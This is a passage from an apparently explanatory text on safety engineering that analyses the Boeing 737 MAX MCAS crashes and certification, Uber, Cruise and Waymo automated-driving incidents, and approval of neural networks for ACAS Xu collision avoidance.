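| Left sensor compared with the right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Switches that cut off the electric trim | Off, on again, then off for good | Not used | Off, then apparently on again |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed after about 12 minutes, killing 189 | Crashed after about 6 minutes, killing 157 |

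On all three flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots received alerts that their instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

The first crew countered several commands before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut off the trim again. The pilots used the hand-operated trim wheel for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing readings and a warning light. Indonesia's investigators found no entry about the stick shaker or the cut-out switches in the aircraft's log, so the next crew could not learn from it what had solved the problem.

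On flight 610, the first officer had to ask a controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed. The crew countered MCAS twice and then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command with the trim switches until the last few. By then the captain had handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter.

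Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, centred on using the cut-out switches. The agency called the order an interim measure while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a software fix there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The estimate was made public a year later.

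The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches, but they had not first brought the nose fully back into trim. The switches also disconnect the pilots' electric trim, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The engines were still at take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating, and the air loads on the tail apparently made the trim wheel too stiff to turn by hand. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up trim commands, which suggests that the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again and pushed the nose down.

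### The dispute over the pilots

Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Most concerned the aircraft's design, approval and maintenance, but one concerned the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication.

Investigators disagreed more sharply over the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed it to MCAS acting on a false sensor reading. The NTSB and the French BEA, which had both taken part in the investigation, published objections. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the statement of cause, but said that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft. The BEA thought the crew's actions and coordination had also contributed, particularly in the first minute or so, before MCAS acted. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the false reading to an electrical fault,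 but the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

None of these bodies was entirely detached, since Ethiopia's government owned the airline and the United States had certified the aircraft. A skilled crew might well have saved flight 302, but a designer has to know whether nearly every ordinary crew would do so, on any day and without warning. Much of the argument comes from treating these as the same question. When it announced its 2019 recommendations, the NTSB said that it was examining the assumptions about crews, not analysing what these pilots did. Each of the three crews responded differently, and none immediately carried out the procedure that Boeing had counted on. Three is a small sample, but the design depended on such failures being very rare.

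### A "major" hazard

Boeing's hazard assessment considered MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it could without good reason. It classed the hazard in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The NTSB traced the classification to several assumptions:

- Pilots would easily recognise the fault from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column.
- They could return to level flight using the column alone or the trim.
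- They would see a continuing nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure.

Boeing used these assumptions about how pilots would respond for all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In its flight test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to reduce heavy control forces. In practice, Boeing expected a response within about four seconds.

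Boeing checked its classification with pilots in a simulator. The testers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. The testers did not simulate a failed sensor, so there was no stick shaker and no disagreement between the displayed speeds or altitudes. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement regardless of its cause. But on the accident flights, the faulty sensor that triggered the movement also produced most of the distractions. Air France's simulator exercise for unreliable speeds had similarly left out the error messages.

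In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not change the classification.

### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot tightens a turn until the wing nears a stall. That version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, so a false angle reading in ordinary flight would not have triggered it.

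In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall with the flaps up. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS move it up to 2.5 degrees, four times the previous limit. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high g-force, so Boeing also dropped the high g-force condition for activating MCAS, which left activation dependent on a single sensor.

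Boeing had pilots try the new version of MCAS in a motion simulator and kept the classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel with experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign or European authorities, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In a letter to the FAA, the panel's chairman wrote that MCAS had gone from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering the consequences of designing software for one purpose and then modifying it for another, a question that also applies to Ariane 5's alignment program.

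The classification in turn made a single sensor acceptable. If a sensor gave a falsely high reading once in 200,000 flight hours, it would be within the limit for a major condition, which is about one in 100,000. The same rate would be 50 times the limit for a hazardous condition and 5,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic classification would also have ruled out the design however reliable the sensor was, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

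### What the manuals left out

In 2016, Boeing asked the FAA's pilot-training specialists to let it leave MCAS out of the crew manual. They agreed, believing the system acted only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots never fly. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived those specialists about a change that let MCAS act at low speeds. A jury acquitted the more senior of the two pilots in 2022.

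Boeing had a commercial reason to leave MCAS out of the manual, because it had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX. There was also a technical argument that pilots can turn off a runaway stabiliser without knowing the cause, and that manuals are already long. This argument is weaker because MCAS did not move the stabiliser continuously. It moved it for about ten seconds and stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches, so a crew who had not read about MCAS had little reason to expect it to start again five seconds later.

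An alert that might have helped was also missing. Boeing intended every MAX to warn its crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the FAA found that the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display.

### Who made the findings

Under the Organization Designation Authorization program, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees make many of the findings that a design meets the rules. Boeing selects and pays these employees, and the FAA decides which findings to keep for itself. To decide sensibly, the FAA has to know which parts of the design are new or dangerous.

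AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel concluded the FAA's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS prevented it from properly assessing Boeing's proposals. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority and, according to Insurance Journal (2019), too few FAA specialists on the project. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that Boeing withheld key information from regulators and pilots. The US House Transportation Committee's own report went further, with sections on conflicts of interest and a "History of FAA Bias Favoring Boeing".

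Delegation is hard to avoid. When the FAA reviewed the repaired MAX, it made every finding about the MCAS changes itself. More than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the work across 22 months, about 30 years of work for one person, mostly on one function. The FAA could not do this for every system on every new aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general. Its chairman noted that the American certification process had helped produce an exemplary safety record, and asked whether a less bureaucratic version would let engineers on both sides talk more freely about what mattered.

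The FAA certified the MAX as a change to an existing design, under a mixture of requirements dating from 1967 onwards. Boeing had to reassess the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected. The review panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects. The new engines altered the handling, so Boeing added software that could move the tail in response to readings from an existing sensor. The process made the problem easier to miss because each step might look modest to the people reviewing it.

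### Where a correct analysis would have caught it

The hazard assessment was the first good opportunity to ask what the pilots would see and feel if one angle-of-attack sensor read too high just after take-off. Boeing's engineers could have answered that from the design, because they knew which systems used the sensor. The answer would have included the stick shaker, disagreeing speed and altitude readings, and MCAS moving the tail every time the pilots released the trim switches.

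The next step would have been to give airline crews all of this at once in a simulator, without warning. If some had lost control, the hazard would have counted as catastrophic, and the rule on single failures would have forced Boeing to change the design. The March 2016 revision was the last obvious time to run this test, since Boeing was already putting pilots back in the simulator.

Later checks could not make up for this. Software testers would have entered a high angle of attack, seen the stabiliser move and recorded a pass. STPA might have led analysts to the right question, since it requires them to identify when a nose-down command would be unsafe. A conventional study of what happens when each component fails might have done the same. It is less certain that crews in simulator tests would have failed often enough to worry anyone. The 2012 test suggests that some would have responded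 too slowly even without the extra alarms.

The NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider the effect of every alert a failure could set off when they assume that pilots will respond quickly. It also wanted cockpit tools to help pilots identify which failure to deal with first.

### The redesign

The FAA allowed the MAX back into service in November 2020. Boeing had changed the flight control software in four main ways:

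- **Two sensors.** MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it stays off for the rest of the flight. The differences on the accident flights were about 20 and 59 degrees.
- **One activation.** MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes high. It cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value, whatever the pilots do with the trim switches.
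- **Limited authority.** It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the nose with the column.
- **Cross-checking computers.** The aircraft's two flight control computers monitor each other's stabiliser commands and shut down erroneous ones.

A computer comparing two sensors can detect that one is wrong but not which one. Turning MCAS off when the sensors disagree is reasonable, because the aircraft needs it only near a stall and a pilot can fly without it. The A330 needs its stall protection more, so its designers gave it three sensors.

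The fourth change came from repeating the safety analysis. Boeing and the FAA found another possible failure in the flight control computers, unrelated to the sensors, from which recovery also depended on pilots reacting in time. The failure was extremely unlikely, but the FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Repairing only the fault that caused the crashes would have left this second hazard in the aircraft.

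Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, made the sensor-disagreement alert standard and proposed new training. The sensor's manufacturer added a final independent check to its repair instructions. These measures still rely on people, but as a second line of defence.

### The 2020 reform and its exceptions

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each employee who exercises delegated authority, and the law prohibits interference with them. The FAA cannot delegate findings on a critical or novel feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

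Some of this is visible in later approvals. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. It had also required design changes, including to the flight control software. This is the agency's own account, but it describes roughly the involvement that the review panel had found missing. The agency certified the larger MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft approved under the law's full requirements, after nearly 1,000 test flights.

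The FAA also issued a rule in 2024 requiring manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal arrangements for finding and reducing risks. The same year, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against them. Both new MAX models again received amendments to the old type certificate, so the older approach to derivative aircraft remains in use after the reform.

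Cockpit alerts are the clearest case of delay. The law set a December 2022 deadline, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern alerting system that helps crews sort out simultaneous warnings. Boeing had not finished the MAX 7 or MAX 10 by then. According to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, Congress waived the deadline for both and instead required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

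The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes two safety improvements. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other measurements to check the two physical sensors. The other is a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. From October 2027, every new MAX must have both to receive its airworthiness certificate. Every MAX already flying must have them by October 2029.

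A safety argument for the waiver was that pilots move between MAX models and could be confused if some had a different alerting system. The changes Congress chose also deal directly with what went wrong on the accident flights. But airlines may fly older MAX aircraft without these changes, relying on the 2020 redesign, until eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

### The fault in aborted landings

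In September 2026, the FAA began examining a different software fault on the MAX, this one in the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route and guides the autopilot along it. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that automated guidance can disengage when pilots abandon a precision approach with the autopilot on and then change the route. The autopilot falls back to a simpler way of controlling pitch, leaving the pilots more to do. The fault is in software versions 14 and 14.1, and Boeing does not expect a permanent fix until 2028.

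Pilots at the Canadian airline WestJet found the fault in 2024 while checking a MAX before it entered service. According to Boursorama's *Selon une note de service, WestJet a été la première à signaler*, a French translation of a Reuters report, the airline was the first to tell Boeing, in November 2024, and supplied data. According to CNA's *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*, Boeing told Reuters that it had informed all 737 operators in August 2026, 21 months later. A slow repair may be defensible for a minor fault, since a hurried change can introduce a worse one. The delay in telling other airlines is harder to justify, because a notice takes little effort and pilots could have prepared.

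On 2 October, an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern. The board's reason was that pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" and get clear indications, according to *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk* (Versprille, 2026). Boeing will send airlines a bulletin on how to respond and is working on a procedure for turning the guidance back on. The FAA will alert airlines and foreign regulators to the bulletin. The decision also removed an obstacle to certifying the MAX 10, because the FAA had said it would delay certification until the board reached a conclusion.

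The finding is plausible. Losing guidance is much less dangerous than having a computer move the tail against the pilots, and this fault does not come with a stick shaker and false speeds. But the argument again depends on pilots noticing a change and responding correctly, this time close to the ground during one of the busiest parts of a flight. The best evidence would be simulator trials in which crews met the fault without warning, because the existence of a procedure is weak evidence that crews will use it, as Air France 447 showed.

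Southwest, United, American and Alaska all say that they fly no aircraft with the faulty version of the software, and United has refused new aircraft that have it. In *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, Ostrower (2026) reports that U.S. airlines had avoided the update for years because of several other faults, and had kept a version that is nearly a decade old. This is a sensible choice in the short term, because they know the old version's weaknesses and have trained their crews to work around them. However, the newer software gets less use in service as a result, so its remaining faults may take longer to appear. The airlines can't avoid it indefinitely, because the MAX 7 and MAX 10 both rely on the latest versions.

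## Self-driving car crashes

No federal authority in the United States has to approve automated driving systems before they are used, as the FAA had to approve the 737 MAX before it could carry passengers. These systems use sensors and software to drive a car without continuous human control. A car driven by one of them killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and another badly injured a pedestrian in California in 2023. Investigators found no failed component in either car. Both systems combined behaviour learned from data with rules that engineers wrote, and those rules caused much of the harm.

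### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A Volvo SUV driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman shortly before ten at night. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

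The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
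|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
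| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around it; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The hold ends, an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no past movement. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

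The hold on braking applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or required braking to change faster than 5 metres per second cubed. For one second, the system checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act, without alerting her. Uber added the hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision, and not if it could only reduce the speed of impact.

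By a rough calculation, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph within Uber's braking limit. At that speed it covered this distance in 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have been early enough. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, well above Uber's limit. Braking that hard would have stopped it in about 21 metres, but brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit the pedestrian, though much more slowly.

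### The rules around the classifier

Developers usually train models to label objects, so the changing labels were probably learned behaviour. The rest of the sequence followed from ordinary design choices, including the discarded positions, the hold and the limit on braking when a collision was unavoidable. Engineers can design the surrounding software to tolerate a classifier's mistakes. After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed it to predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and removed the hold. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Uber was testing its own fix on a crash it already understood, but the result is consistent with the stopping distances.

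Volvo had fitted the SUV with automatic emergency braking, but another design choice switched off this backup whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash, so they could probably have kept this protection from the start.

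That left the operator to prevent the crash. Video showed her looking down towards where she had put her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Such experience makes people monitor less, as Bainbridge had warned. The previous autumn, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

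The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber relied on her to notice a hazard without an alert, after many uneventful trips, so a different operator might eventually have made the same mistake.

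### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. One was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

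| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The robotaxi predicts that the woman will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. Its speed has risen from 5.5 to 13.5 mph since she stepped into the road |
| −4.8 | The paths it predicts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
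| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane about 21 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | It commands braking and steering because something is occupying the road |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops again after about 20 feet |

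Exponent's report identifies the first prediction, that the woman would leave the lane before the robotaxi arrived, as machine-learned. She did leave in time, but Koopman objects that the car accelerated on the basis of that prediction. California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and accelerating left the car less time to respond when she came back. The intermittent detection was probably learned behaviour too.

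The car was designed to pull over. Developers call a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash a "minimal risk condition", and after a minor collision a car is usually safer at the kerb than in traffic. Cruise also had reason to move its cars because stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency vehicles. But this car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so its response, like Ariane's shutdown rule, suited a different event from the one that had occurred.

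The car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before a remote assistant could look at the scene. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a stop. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

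Cruise staff called the requirement to track a pedestrian through such a sequence an "insane hypothetical". The full sequence is certainly rare, but Cruise could have required a car to stay still after hitting something that might be a person without foreseeing that a Nissan would throw someone into its lane. The system had already treated the object in the road as a possible pedestrian when it braked.

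### What Cruise disclosed

More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company was briefing regulators and reporters the next day. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging, but reporters saw a version that ended at impact. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, left the dragging out.

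The dispute was sharpest with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which said Cruise had not told it about the dragging at their meeting. Cruise's side said it had tried to play the full video but had internet problems. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, citing this failure to disclose as one reason, according to a statement by Cruise. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff. GM abandoned the robotaxis in 2024, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025).

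Quinn Emanuel's report blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the report contains almost nothing about the two companies' dealings with each other. Koopman recommends reading both commissioned reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give, which makes their admissions more persuasive than their excuses.

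### Operational design domain and harm without a fault

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Uber's domain covered mapped routes in Tempe at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The software restricted automated driving to these routes, but the operator had to judge the weather.

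Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on these routes, and Uber trained them to expect this. But the software's design did not account for jaywalking, so Uber had approved the system for conditions the system could not handle. Uber could have improved the software or chosen easier roads. After the crash it did both, restricting tests to a one-mile loop at 25 mph.

Conditions can also change while a car is on the road. In December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Stopping protects the people nearest the car, but the blocked traffic can delay an ambulance several streets away.

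ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without a fault. These hazards can come from foreseeable misuse or from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in what the designers specified or in what the sensors and algorithms can do. Leveson identified the same problem in the English chemical reactor.

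ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Developers can deal with known dangerous situations by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. Uber did not need to search for the hazard in the Tempe crash, because jaywalking was already a known one. Cruise apparently did not know that a person could be thrown from a neighbouring lane, or its staff had dismissed the possibility. No search can prove that there are no unknown dangerous situations left, so developers have to argue that any that remain are rare enough.

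Two other documents extend this work:

- UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, asks developers of autonomous products for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It lists subjects that the argument must cover but sets no pass mark for driving. It also asks developers to track measurements in service that would show if an assumption in the argument was wrong.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It adds guidance on setting safety requirements for a learned component, choosing and checking its data, testing it and monitoring it after release.

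For the Uber car, ISO/PAS 8800 would lead engineers to ask whether the training data included people pushing bicycles at night, and how often an object's label could change before the rest of the system became unsafe. Under UL 4600, they would have to justify relying on one operator. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, has a stake in such methods, but Uber needed to answer these questions under any standard. Following the documents doesn't guarantee good answers.

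### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the strongest public evidence that an automated system can crash less than people do. Its researchers compare crashes per mile in driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in similar places. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these studies. In the earlier one, which covered 7.1 million miles, the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 per cent lower than the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent lower. The later one covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

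A separate study used liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent against recent vehicles with modern driver assistance, which suggests that comparing new cars with old ones explains little of the gap.

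The choice of human benchmark affects all these figures. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. They must also adjust for the type of road and vehicle. Independent replication would be useful because Waymo was involved in the research. But errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to erase an 80 per cent reduction, and the insurance data also indicate a reduction.

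*Where ADS Crashes Differ* offers a partial check that needs no mileage figures, because it examines the mix of crash types. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them at intersections, and an automated fleet has 45 over the same distance, 3 of them at intersections. The intersection share is then 30 per cent for human drivers and about 7 per cent for the automated fleet. The study finds that the mix is consistent with Waymo's results by crash type. It can't confirm the overall reduction in crashes, because the mix would be the same if every type of crash doubled.

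There is less evidence on deaths. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, short of the 275 million without a death that RAND calculated were needed. Those miles also span several software versions and a growing number of cities, so the average record may not apply to a new release or an unfamiliar place. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children are getting off.

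### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then setting off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation:

1. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses.
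2. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to get out of the way.

The old feature had apparently caused no such trouble until the predictions changed. Similarly, an update to the Boeing 777's reference unit had exposed an older error. Accuracy tests of the new predictions might have missed the problem, because the danger came from how another part of the software used them.

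Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked the defect to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The November repair could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and then relied on the assistant's wrong answer.

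Waymo says it is better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief also praises the Austin school district for reducing violations by human drivers, which had exceeded 10,000 a year. That total can't establish Waymo's claim, though it may be true, because people drive far more cars past far more buses. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a school bus. Even a favourable rate would not excuse a known defect, and Waymo's safety board decided on the recall after considering how often people make the same mistake.

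On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported finishing the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if the violations were concentrated in the winter. NHTSA will have to distinguish cars that repeated the original error from cars that passed buses for other reasons, such as bad advice from an assistant.

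### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

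The car's quick reaction almost certainly reduced her injuries. But the comparison is with a driver in "this same situation", so it doesn't address whether the car should have been going 17 mph there. NHTSA notes that it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. If the car had braked just as hard over the same distance from slightly below 16 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. A cautious parent might well have been driving more slowly than that. NHTSA is investigating how the system is meant to behave near schools, including its speed.

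### Who has to approve what

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which don't test how well software drives. NHTSA mainly acts afterwards, by requiring crash reports, investigating defects and overseeing recalls. States decide who may operate on their roads. California's DMV had the power to stop Cruise through its permit system. The NTSB found that insufficient oversight by Arizona contributed to the crash in Tempe. It also asked NHTSA to require anyone testing an automated system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which had been voluntary. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the request in its reply.

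Countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations, including Japan and the members of the European Union, require vehicles to be approved before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. It was not written for robotaxis in city streets. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving that would require a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service.

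An approval process would have given someone outside Uber a reason to ask why the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. It would have been less likely to catch Waymo's school-bus defect, which arrived in a routine update to cars already carrying passengers. Regulators could review every update before release, but that would delay repairs such as Waymo's November fix, which reached the whole fleet in only 12 days. A more workable rule might require advance review only for changes to safety-critical behaviour, but such changes can be hard to identify. Waymo's August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, which altered what its cars did at school buses.

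## Approving neural networks in aircraft

Unlike American carmakers, aircraft makers need approval before putting learned software into service. Luettig and colleagues report that, as of late 2024, no commercial aircraft contained any AI component, even in its entertainment system. The usual evidence for flight software suits hand-written programs but fits neural networks badly. The best-studied example is a set of small research networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

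### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

ACAS Xu is a newer generation of collision avoidance system than TCAS, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried. It advises a drone to turn left or right instead of telling pilots to climb or descend. Its designers built a mathematical model of encounters between two aircraft, calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

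The system has 45 networks and chooses one according to its previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. That network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

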